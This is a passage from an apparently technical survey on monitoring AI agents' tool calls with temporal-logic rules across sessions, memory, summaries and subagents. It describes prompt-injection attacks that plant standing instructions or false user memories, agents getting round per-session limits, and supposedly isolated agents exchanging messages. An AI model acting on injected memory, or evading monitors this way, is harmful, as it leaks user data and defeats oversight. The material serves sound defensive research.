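| C | pay | receipt | Monday violates the rule | satisfied |

Cutting the trace causes false alarms for Rules A and C and can hide a leak under Rule B. Joining the sessions can also cause a false alarm under Rule B. If nothing from Monday's salary file reaches Tuesday's session, the email can't reveal any salaries, but the joined trace still violates the rule.

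### Rules that survive cutting and joining

Cutting preserves compliance with a rule if both parts of any compliant trace comply, wherever it is cut. Joining preserves compliance if any two compliant traces, joined end to end, form a compliant trace.

| Rule | Survives cutting | Survives joining |
|---|---|---|
| no single refund above 42 dollars | yes | yes |
| Rule A | no | yes |
| Rule B | yes | no |
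| Rule C | no | yes |
| at most two transfers | yes | no |
| exactly one payment | no | no |

Rules that require a step tend to remain true when traces are joined. Rule A is equivalent to G(¬pay ∨ O yes), and Rule C to G(¬pay ∨ F receipt). If O yes or F receipt is true at an event, a particular yes or receipt in the trace makes it true, and adding events at either end doesn't remove it. The same holds for X, Y, U and S, as long as "not" applies only to propositions. Rule B contains a second G, which covers all later events, so the events that joining adds can break it.

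When a compliant trace is cut in two, the first part always complies if the rule is a safety property, like Rules A and B. The last part always complies if the rule is G followed by a formula with only future operators, like Rules B and C.

When a harness enforces rules on each session separately, it is too strict about required steps and too lenient about prohibitions. It blocks Tuesday's payment under Rule A, so the agent has to ask again, and it allows the email under Rule B. An agent that can start new sessions can also get around a limit of two transfers by making two in each session.

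### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

One published safety rule depends explicitly on the cut. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for limiting the damage from prompt injection. Within a session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- (a) It can process untrustworthy input.
- (b) It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- (c) It can change state or communicate externally.

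If a task needs all three in one session, a human must supervise the agent, or the developer must provide another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message with hidden instructions, collects private emails and sends them to the attacker.

If a, b and c are true when the agent actually does these things, the rule becomes ¬(F a ∧ F b ∧ F c). Like Rule B, it survives cutting but not joining. (Meta's version is stricter because it limits what the agent can do, even if the agent never does it.)

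Meta also allows an agent's configuration to change in some ways during a session. An agent may browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate and gain access to internal systems. The formula above rejects this session because it has all three properties, though at different times. Meta says the aim is to break the chain from a to b to c.

That aim, written literally as an order of events, would be ¬F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)). This formula accepts the order b, a, c, in which the assistant reads the private emails, then the spam, and then sends the emails to the attacker. A better version is G(c → ¬(O a ∧ O b)), which rejects this leak but allows the change from browsing to internal systems. It has the same form as FORGE's policy on secrets and untrusted text.

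Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, but doesn't discuss memory that lasts between sessions. Suppose the assistant reads the spam in one session and saves a note about it. In the next session, it loads the note, reads private emails and can send messages. The second session has all three properties only if the owner counts the assistant's own note as untrustworthy input.

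### What memory carries across the cut

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind. An email falsely states that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the instruction as a preference and apply it to every later invoice.

To measure such attacks, they built sequences of tasks from AgentDojo, with one session per task. Each session started with a fresh context window, but a memory system added stored information to the user's request. The attacker's text appeared once, normally in a tool result during the first task session, and the attacker then did nothing more. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded in at least one later session, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent:

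| Memory system | Simple attack text | Text optimised for the memory system | After about 50 harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

The last column also mixes tasks from different domains, so the conversation history doesn't explain the whole difference. A run counts toward these rates even if only one later task went wrong. In the last column's setting, the attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks.

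A monitor that starts a new trace each session misses this attack even with a suitable rule. For example, the rule G(read → (¬send W confirm)) forbids the agent from sending anything after it reads untrusted text until the user confirms. On Monday, the agent reads the email and sends nothing. On Tuesday, it retrieves the instruction from memory, so the new trace contains no read and the agent can forward an invoice without breaking the rule.

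Memory can also contain false facts about the user. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented user memories, which the assistants could use after that content was gone. Such a memory might say that the user approves all payments to Acme. The harness should therefore never set user_yes based on text in memory. Prompt-injection filters do not fully solve this problem, since *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences cover memory attacks only partly.

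### Storing the monitor's state

The harness can save the monitor's state when a session ends and load it when the next one starts. This gives the same verdicts as joining the traces, because an automaton's later verdicts depend only on its current state and the events that follow. For rules A, B and C, the harness has to save only one small value per rule. For rules with variables it also has to save their tables, and for limits, their counters. For a system like ContrAgent, which rewrites formulas, it would also have to save each rule's remaining formula.

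For Rule B, carrying over the state is often too strict, because reading the salary file once would stop the agent from ever emailing outsiders again. A more precise approach is to label individual notes. The harness labels any note the agent writes after reading a secret as "secret", and loading that note makes read_secret true in the new session. Sessions that load no secret notes can still send email.

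The benefit of labelling notes individually depends on how often the memory system retrieves secret ones. Yang and colleagues found that, with the simple attack text, Graphiti retrieved at least part of the attacker's content in 33% of later sessions and A-MEM in 90%. After the long history of harmless conversations, the rates ranged from 5% to 44%. If A-MEM retrieved secret notes in 90% of sessions, labelling them individually would help little.

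Labels also have to spread to copies. An agent that loads a secret note may repeat its content in a new one. With the optimised text, the attacker's content came only from entries written or changed after the original attack in 13% of the A-MEM sessions that retrieved it, and in 18% of those for Graphiti. Labelling only the original entry would have missed these cases.

Approvals and unmet obligations need different treatment because they remain valid even if the model has no record of them. If the agent loses its record of paying Acme, Acme still needs a receipt. The harness should store approvals and obligations in its own table, organised by invoice, where the agent can't edit them.

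If sessions share the table, two running at once could both load the same unused approval and pay twice, so the harness has to check the approval and mark it as used in a single step. If the owner changes a rule, the saved state may not fit the new automaton. The harness then has to recompute the state from the full record, which is a good reason to keep that record.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

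The model can also lose information within a session. When a conversation gets too long for the model's context window, a harness may replace older messages with a summary. The trace stays complete, so a monitor that reads it still has the user's original approval, but the summary may omit that approval or the fact that a receipt is due. The harness can add such facts to the summary from its own table.

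Propositions that search the model's input are less reliable after a summary. Suppose the user approves invoice 17 and then withdraws the approval, but the summary mentions only the approval. A predicate such as ContrAgent's `In` could match the summary and record a new approval after the withdrawal. A summary can also turn "pay it, but only after 1 June" into "the user approved the payment". This is another reason to look for approvals only in the user's own messages.

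Yang and colleagues provide indirect evidence of what summaries lose. Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, stored at least part of the simple attack text in 61% of runs, compared with at least 97% for each of the other four systems. Yang and colleagues suggest that Mem0's extraction may drop some information. This loss helped to stop an attack, but extraction might also drop a user's condition or withdrawal, a possibility they didn't test.

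Retrieval can lose information too. In one inspected banking run, Graphiti stored the attacker's text word for word but omitted it from the facts it returned for a later task. Checking that a withdrawal is in memory therefore doesn't show that the model received it.

For secrecy, a summary should inherit the labels of everything it summarises, like any other text the model writes.

### Runs that may never end

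Rule C gets its final verdict when the run ends, but an agent that handles incoming invoices may run for weeks. If it pays suppliers all day and sends each receipt an hour later, a receipt may be due at every moment, so ∀x G(pay(x) → F receipt(x)) may stay currently violated even though every receipt arrives. If the agent never sends one of the receipts, the rule also stays currently violated for as long as the run continues. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether the agent has missed a receipt.

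The owner therefore has to decide when to judge the rule:

| Method | When the harness judges the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| deadline | a fixed time after each payment | the owner has to choose a suitable limit |
| checkpoint | at set times, such as every midnight, as if the run ended then | a payment just before midnight fails |
| end-of-session reminder | after prompting the agent for anything still due | the session may never end, or may crash first |

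Deadlines are usually the best choice because they give every payment the same amount of time. With a limit of 24 hours, the rule becomes ∀x G(pay(x) → F≤24h receipt(x)). ContrAgent's `Since` predicate measures the time since an earlier event, but Xiao and colleagues evaluate predicates only when an event occurs. If the agent pays and then does nothing, no event triggers the check, so the harness should add a clock event at regular intervals.

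Checkpoints are easier to run because the harness can check everything at once. To avoid false alarms, it can report a missing receipt only if that receipt was already owed at the previous midnight. Each payment then has between 24 and 48 hours to get its receipt, depending on when the agent made it.

A reminder gives the agent a chance to correct its mistake, which a deadline or a checkpoint alone does not. ContrAgent sends this reminder at the end of a session, but a harness could also send one 20 hours after the payment and record a failure at 24 hours if the receipt is still missing. If the session ends before then, the harness should carry the pending receipt and its deadline over to the next session.

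### Subagents and delegated approval

An agent can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task. Suppose the office agent reads the salary file, gets the user's approval and starts two subagents. One pays Acme, and the other emails the receipt. The harness can put all the events in one merged trace, keep a separate trace for each agent, or use a nested trace. A nested trace places each subagent's events inside the parent's call that started that subagent, and records what the agents passed to each other.

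| Rule | Merged trace | Separate traces | Nested trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | satisfied | violated by the paying subagent | satisfied if the approval came with the task |
| B | violated | satisfied by every agent | violated if the email subagent's instructions may depend on the salary file |
| C | satisfied | violated by the paying subagent | satisfied when both subagents have finished |

Merging the agents' traces has the same effects as joining sessions, and separating them has the same effects as cutting. A merged trace must also order events from different agents, and their time order can differ from their causal order. The nested trace needs more information but lets a rule refer to what each agent received.

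A user's approval given to a parent agent can reasonably cover a subagent's payment if the invoice, amount and payee are the same, because the user probably doesn't care which agent makes the payment. However, a message from the parent that "the user has approved this" is only a model's output, so the harness should attach its own record of the approval.

An agent that delegates a payment should transfer the record of the user's approval to the subagent instead of copying it, because two subagents with copies could each pay once. If the user withdraws the approval while a subagent is working, the subagent has to learn of this before it pays. Access to the payment account doesn't by itself authorize the subagent to pay. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and advises security teams to verify on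 whose behalf it acts.

ContrAgent treats other agents' actions as part of an agent's environment, so the parent's approval can be an assumption in the subagent's rule. Its `Depth` predicate counts levels of delegation. An owner could use G(Call(pay) → Depth ≤ 1) to stop a subagent's own subagents from making payments. Xiao and colleagues leave methods for combining rules across several agents to future work.

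A subagent's read should restrict the parent once the subagent's answer arrives. If a subagent reads the salaries and returns a summary, the parent's later emails may depend on them. Before the answer arrives, the parent has received nothing from that read. Similarly, the parent's read should restrict a subagent if the parent wrote the subagent's instructions after the read.

Causal Past Logic can express this without merging the traces. Bollig defines an operator P, where P φ holds if φ was true at the current event or at any event, in any agent, that causally precedes it. The harness can check ¬P read_secret before an email and P user_yes before a payment. The same checks also cover a chain of several subagents.

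The check works only if the record includes every channel between the agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident and reported in August 2026 that agents assumed to be isolated had exchanged messages.

### What tracing standards record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It records each operation as a span, with a start and end time, and can link a span to the operation that started it. An OpenTelemetry trace is therefore often a tree of operations, closer to the nested trace above than to a simple sequence.

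OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` operation for calling an agent and a `gen_ai.conversation.id` attribute that identifies the conversation, session or thread. Software should fill in this ID when it is readily available, such as when a framework manages the chat history. Developers who manage the history themselves can choose whether to add it. The attributes listed for `invoke_agent` don't include the calling agent or the parent conversation.

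A newer edition of OpenTelemetry's conventions separates calls to remote agents from calls to agents in the same program, and adds an `invoke_workflow` operation. The conventions may still change. Wang (2026) reports that, as of 21 August 2026, they were marked "Development" and had no official release in their new repository.

A monitor that groups events by conversation ID puts a parent agent and its subagents in one trace if they share an ID, and in separate traces if each has its own. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal for the website software Drupal, describes tags that the project invented to link the calls of a parent and its subagents. One of these tags has the same value for all of them. Every program that displays the calls has to interpret the tags itself, so the proposal would map them to the standard attribute,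 `gen_ai.conversation.id`.

A conversation ID also doesn't show what memory has carried over from earlier sessions. OpenTelemetry has an attribute for the data source an agent uses, but it identifies the whole store, not the session that wrote a particular note. Recording message text is optional because the text may contain sensitive data, so the default record may not include the user's approval. To apply Rules A and B across sessions and subagents, an owner has to add the approval's ID, the parent call's ID and the source of every note the agent loads.

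## Which requirements can no ordering of tool calls express?

An owner may want an agent to be honest, to treat customers equally or to let its user cancel at any time. No formula over the recorded events can express such a requirement if two situations produce the same trace and only one of them breaks the requirement.

The test works because a formula's verdict depends only on the trace. In ContrAgent, for example, Xiao and colleagues use a fixed function to turn the event history into the monitored trace, and every predicate is a fixed test of recorded data. Two situations with the same recorded data therefore get the same verdict under every rule. The earlier argument about noninterference also relied on traces shared by the copying agent and the random agent.

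| Requirement | Two situations with the same trace | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| tell customers nothing false | the agent writes "your printer is in stock" when it is, or when it isn't | richer events, such as the stock level |
| give refunds only for good reasons | the agent refunds a broken printer because it is broken, or because the customer threatened a bad review | a second run without the threat |
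| include the main point in every summary | none, if the trace contains both texts and the request | none of these, because someone has to judge the text |
| treat customers equally | the agent refuses Ben's claim as it refuses all such claims, or it refuses only Ben's | a comparison of runs |
| make errors in under 1% of runs | the same faulty run comes from an agent with an error rate of 0.5%, or 5% | many runs and statistics |
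| let the user cancel at any time | the user never presses the cancel button, which works, or doesn't | a branching-time logic, or a record of whether the button works |
| call a tool an even number of times | none | a stronger logic, or a counter |

A requirement can still be impossible to express when no such pair exists, as the summary and the even number show. The trace then contains the necessary information, but the propositions may leave it out or the logic may not be expressive enough to use it.

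### Meaning and purpose

Suppose a shop's agent writes, "Your printer is in stock." Recording the message doesn't show whether it is true, because the words are the same either way. If the harness also records the stock level, the rule G(claims_in_stock → stock > 0) can catch the false version. But the rule covers only claims about stock, so if the agent says that the printer is quiet, the harness needs another source of facts.

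A rule over tool calls can't require an agent to give a refund for the right reason. Suppose a customer's printer is broken and the customer also threatens to leave a bad review. The calls look the same whichever of these persuaded the agent. Adding a "reason" field doesn't solve this, because the agent can write "broken" in both cases. The shop's owner can require evidence of damage before every refund, but that rule concerns whether the customer was entitled to the money, rather than why the agent refunded it. Entitlement may be what the shop cares about.

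To learn whether the threat mattered, the owner can repeat the case without it. If the agent refuses the refund in the second run, the threat probably influenced the first decision. (A single repeat isn't conclusive if the agent's answers vary by chance.)

Even if the trace contains both the full document and its summary, no temporal operator can identify the document's main point. A fixed rule could require the summary to mention every amount above 10,000 euros, but a contract summary could satisfy that rule and still omit that the contract ends next month.

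### How well does a substitute work?

An ordering of tool calls also cannot express the requirement that an agent base its answer on what it has read. An agent that opens the right file can answer from that file or from its memory of the training data, and the trace is the same in both cases. Elkoussy and Perez therefore substitute their pattern test, which looks for the answer's identifiers, file paths and numbers in the tool results.

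The 1,917 runs came from 160 questions about 16 Python repositories, each asking which file defines a function or class. Three models answered with either a default prompt or a strict one, which told them to refuse if they couldn't find the answer in a file they had opened. In the detailed version of the test, only opened files count, so an agent fails if it reports the right path after seeing it only in a directory listing.

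| Model and prompt | Answer is correct | Answer passes the test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, default | 10.9% | 51.8% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict | 7.9% | 54.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, default | 49.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, strict | 59.7% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, default | 48.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, strict | 48.1% | 13.1% | 3.4% |

Each model gave a correct answer and also passed the test in at most 4.1% of runs. The two larger models were often correct, but almost all their correct answers failed the test. Some of those answers may have come from memory and others from directory listings.

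Qwen3.5-9B passed about half the time, mostly with wrong answers. Elkoussy and Perez describe how a wrong answer can pass. An agent opens `lib/matplotlib/__init__.py` and names that file as the function's location, although the function is elsewhere. The answer passes because the path appeared in what the agent read.

Refusals also pass, since they contain nothing to check. Under the strict prompt, they made up 91.7% of the passing runs for Qwen3.5-397B, 71.4% for Gemma-4-31B and 16.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. Refusals don't explain Qwen3.5-9B's results, because about nine in ten of its other passing answers under that prompt were wrong.

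Elkoussy and Perez also suggest that the models often answer from memory. As support, they write that the share of correct answers under the default prompt falls from 52.0% to 24.0% as repositories become less popular. Their detailed results show the opposite, with 52.0% for the least popular repositories and 24.0% for the most popular. They also acknowledge that popular repositories tend to differ in size and complexity, so the comparison is weak evidence about memory either way.

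### Why 77.6% agreement can mean almost nothing

The earlier comparison of the pattern test with a language-model judge found 77.6% agreement but a Cohen's kappa of only 0.09. The two figures differ because both labellers rejected most answers. Even if their decisions had been completely unrelated, acceptance rates of 20.9% and 6.4% would have made them agree on about 75.4% of the runs:

0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 0.754

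Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

κ = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09

A test that rejected every answer would have agreed with the judge 93.6% of the time, more often than the pattern test did. The pattern test accepted none of Qwen3.5-397B's answers under the default prompt, and agreement was 97.8%. It accepted about half of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, and agreement was 53.9% under the default prompt and 48.0% under the strict one.

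Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions. The judge could count any tool result as evidence, including a directory listing, while the pattern test counted only opened files.

### Equal treatment of two customers

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask for a refund on a broken printer under warranty, and the agent pays Ana but refuses Ben. Ben's trace alone doesn't show unequal treatment, because an agent that refuses everyone could produce the same trace. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) lists information flow, knowledge and robustness as other requirements that depend on how several runs relate.

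Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL for such comparisons. It adds variables that stand for whole traces. A formula begins with quantifiers such as ∀π ("for every trace π") and ∃π ("for some trace π"), and each proposition carries the name of the trace it refers to. Equal treatment can then be:

∀π ∀π′ (same_claim(π, π′) → (F refund_π ↔ F refund_π′))

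This means that for any two runs with the same kind of claim, the agent gives a refund in both or neither. Here same_claim stands for a list of comparisons at the first event, such as (broken_π ↔ broken_π′) ∧ (in_warranty_π ↔ in_warranty_π′). The formula resembles one of Clarkson and colleagues' examples, in which runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs.

HyperLTL's temporal operators advance through all the traces together, one event at a time. If the formula used G(refund_π ↔ refund_π′), it would fail whenever the agent refunded Ana at the third event and Ben at the fourth, even if the only difference was an extra address lookup in Ben's trace. F avoids this because it holds if the refund happens at any point in the trace.

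The owner still has to decide which facts belong in same_claim. If the list leaves out the warranty, the rule flags a legitimate difference as unfair. If it includes the customer's postcode, an agent can treat two neighbourhoods differently without breaking the rule.

If the harness puts all customers in one log, a rule with variables can check some of this on an ordinary trace by comparing the decision on Ben's claim with an earlier decision on Ana's. If nobody else has made a claim like Ben's, the log contains nothing to compare it with, but the owner can run the agent again with only the name changed.

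A single pair of runs with different outcomes disproves the formula, but matching pairs can't prove it, however many there are. A model checker can prove a HyperLTL formula for a program with a finite model, and Clarkson and colleagues built a prototype checker for part of the logic. Such a model is hard to obtain for a language-model agent. *PACE* (2026), a paper on restricting what agents can do with their tools, points out that reasoning about paired runs requires an adequate model of both, and that a tool's code doesn't necessarily show which inputs the agent will choose.

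The formula is also too strict for an agent that behaves randomly. Suppose the agent refunds each valid claim with probability 90%, whatever the customer's name. Two independent runs then have different outcomes with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, so the formula is false even though the name has no effect. A better requirement for this agent is that Ana and Ben have the same probability of a refund.

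### An error rate below 1%

A temporal formula can define an error, for example as a run that breaks Rule A, but evaluating the formula on one run doesn't show how often such errors happen. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) mentions service level agreements as another kind of requirement that trace properties can't express.

HyperLTL doesn't help with error rates either, because its verdict depends only on which traces are possible. An agent that fails in 0.5% of runs and an agent that fails in 5% can have exactly the same possible traces. Every HyperLTL formula then gives both agents the same verdict. The requirement concerns how probable the traces are, and Clarkson and colleagues left probabilities to future work. (The references in *Linear-time Temporal Logic with Team Semantics* (2020) include HyperPCTL, a later temporal logic for hyperproperties with probabilities.)

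Even a probabilistic logic needs probability estimates, which for an agent have to come from a sample of runs. If an agent makes an error in 1% of runs, the chance that it completes 299 independent runs without an error is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. An owner who sees no errors in 299 runs can therefore claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If one error occurs, the same claim requires 473 runs.

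This holds only if the test runs resemble the agent's later work. If the shop changes the model or its customers start asking for different things, the test results may no longer apply. A counter in the harness can stop the agent after, say, three errors in a month, but this doesn't establish the error rate for the next month.

### Can the user always cancel?

If the user starts a payment and never tries to cancel, the trace is the same whether or not the cancel button works. A rule such as G(cancel → G ¬pay) is useful when someone presses the button, but it holds trivially on this run.

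"Can" refers to runs that could have happened, which branching-time logics describe. They treat the future as a tree in which each path is one possible continuation. A means "on every path", as in CaMeLoT's rules, and E means "on some path". The requirement becomes:

AG(pending → EX cancelled)

In every reachable state with a payment pending, at least one possible next step cancels the payment. Replacing EX with EF would allow the cancellation to come later, perhaps only after several other calls.

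Comparing complete traces isn't always enough. Consider two payment systems. In one, the user can choose to cancel after starting a payment. In the other, the program decides at random, when the payment starts, whether the cancel button will work. Both systems can produce exactly two traces:

start, cancel

start, finish

The first system always lets the user cancel, while in the second the button sometimes doesn't work. You can't tell this from the set of traces, so HyperLTL can't express the requirement. In the same paper, Clarkson and colleagues present a second logic, HyperCTL*, which can express it because its quantifiers may appear anywhere in a formula.

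The formula with EX doesn't specify who chooses to cancel, so it holds if the agent could decide to cancel, even when the user can't make it do so. Alternating-time temporal logic can express that the user has a strategy to cancel no matter what the agent does.

These formulas need a model of the system, but it doesn't have to describe the language model's behaviour in detail. If the harness handles cancellation, a model checker can let the agent propose any call at any time and check only the harness. The harness could also test the cancellation service before each payment and record the result as cancel_available. The ordinary rule G(pending → cancel_available) then works, as long as the service doesn't fail after the test.

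### Even numbers

LTLf also cannot express some rules even when the trace contains all the information needed to check them. Suppose a shop's agent has a tool called `toggle_alarm`, which switches the alarm on if it is off and off if it is on. The alarm is on when the run starts and must be on when it ends, so the agent must call the tool an even number of times. No LTLf formula can express this rule, although the trace shows every call.

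To see why, consider traces in which every event is a toggle. Whether a formula holds at an event then depends only on how many events remain. As that number grows, the truth value of every LTLf formula eventually stops changing:

- A proposition has the same value at every event.
- Once φ and ψ stop changing, so do ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ.
- X φ stops changing one event after φ does.
- For φ U ψ, suppose φ and ψ have both stopped changing. If ψ is true, φ U ψ is true. If both are false, it is false. If φ is true and ψ is false, φ U ψ has the same value as at the next event, so it stays the same.

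Linear temporal logic can't express the requirement that an agent make an even number of toggle calls, because the requirement switches between true and false with every extra call and never settles. Adding past-time operators doesn't let the logic express anything new.

More generally, linear temporal logic defines exactly the star-free languages, as *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) recounts. These are the patterns that regular expressions can describe without the star, which means "repeat any number of times", provided that the expressions may use negation. With t for a toggle and a semicolon for "followed by", this expression uses the star to match an even number of toggles:

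E = ((¬t)\* ; t ; (¬t)\* ; t)\* ; (¬t)\*

Regular expressions are awkward for writing policies. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) notes that they have no direct way to write "not" or "and". Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which De Giacomo and Vardi proposed as a richer alternative to LTLf, combines them with logical operators. As *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) explains for infinite traces, linear dynamic logic has two temporal operators:

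- ⟨r⟩φ holds if some beginning of the trace matches the expression r and φ holds on the rest.
- [r]φ holds if φ holds on the rest after every beginning that matches r.

The alarm rule is ⟨E⟩end, where end means that no events remain. The other operator, [ ], can express the rule that the agent must not unlock the shop while the alarm is off. Let D = (¬t)\* ; t ; E, which matches any prefix containing an odd number of toggles. The rule is then [D]¬unlock.

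De Giacomo and Vardi found that this extra power requires essentially no additional computation. A monitor for the alarm rule needs only two states, one for an even number of toggles so far and one for an odd number.

Another solution is for the harness to record the alarm's state after each event. The rule then becomes G F alarm_on, which on a finite trace means that the alarm is on at the last event. A plain call counter is less convenient because ContrAgent's numeric predicates compare a count with a fixed number, so a developer would have to add a predicate that tests whether the count is even.

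### Nested calls

Some database tools let an agent begin one transaction inside another, and each `end` call closes the most recent one still open. An owner may want every transaction closed by the end of the run, however deeply the agent nests them. Neither LTLf nor LDLf can express this, because every formula in either logic can be translated into a finite automaton, which can't count an unlimited number of open transactions.

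Suppose an automaton for the rule has k states. Among the runs that consist of 1 to k + 1 `begin` calls, at least two must end in the same state. Let these two runs have i and j calls, with i smaller than j. If i `end` calls follow each run, the first has no open transactions, but the second still has j − i open. The automaton is in the same state after both, so it accepts both or rejects both.

The owner can limit nesting to three levels, which a small automaton can track. For unlimited nesting, the harness can keep the current depth in a counter, and the rule becomes G(depth ≥ 0) ∧ G F(depth = 0).

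A counter isn't enough if each call names what it opens or closes. It would accept "open(a), open(b), close(a), close(b)", in which the agent closes a before b. A harness can use a stack, a list from which it always removes the latest entry. If the agent opens and closes each item only once, a formula with variables can also forbid the wrong order:

∀x ∀y (x ≠ y → G(open(x) → ¬F(open(y) ∧ F(close(x) ∧ F close(y)))))

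### Letting a model judge the difficult part

One could argue that any requirement can become a trace rule if a language model judges the difficult part. Let the proposition "acceptable" be true when a model approves a reply. Then G(reply → acceptable) seems to cover honesty, fairness and anything else the owner wants.

This is a proper formula, but nearly all of the requirement now depends on what "acceptable" means. The temporal operator only applies the model's judgement to every reply. The monitor will combine the model's labels correctly even if they are wrong.

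The same-trace test also applies to the model. If the model receives only the agent's message, it can't determine whether the printer is in stock. Giving it the stock level solves the problem, but with that data a fixed comparison might work as well. To judge equal treatment, the model needs other customers' runs. A model is most useful for requirements like the one about summaries, where the text contains the answer but no fixed test can find it.

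Some rules do combine judgement and order. For example, an agent that tells a customer something false may have to correct it before taking their money:

G(false_claim → (¬take_payment W correction))

A model decides whether a message contains a false claim or a correction, and the monitor checks whether these came before or after the payment. In experiments by Alamdari and colleagues, this division of work did better than having a model judge whole logs. The owner can also test the model on the two narrow questions it answers, using messages that people have labelled. Without such labels, the owner can measure only whether two labellers agree. In the study of answers about code, Elkoussy and Perez compared the pattern test with the judge, so the kappa of 0.09 shows that the two disagreed but not which was wrong.
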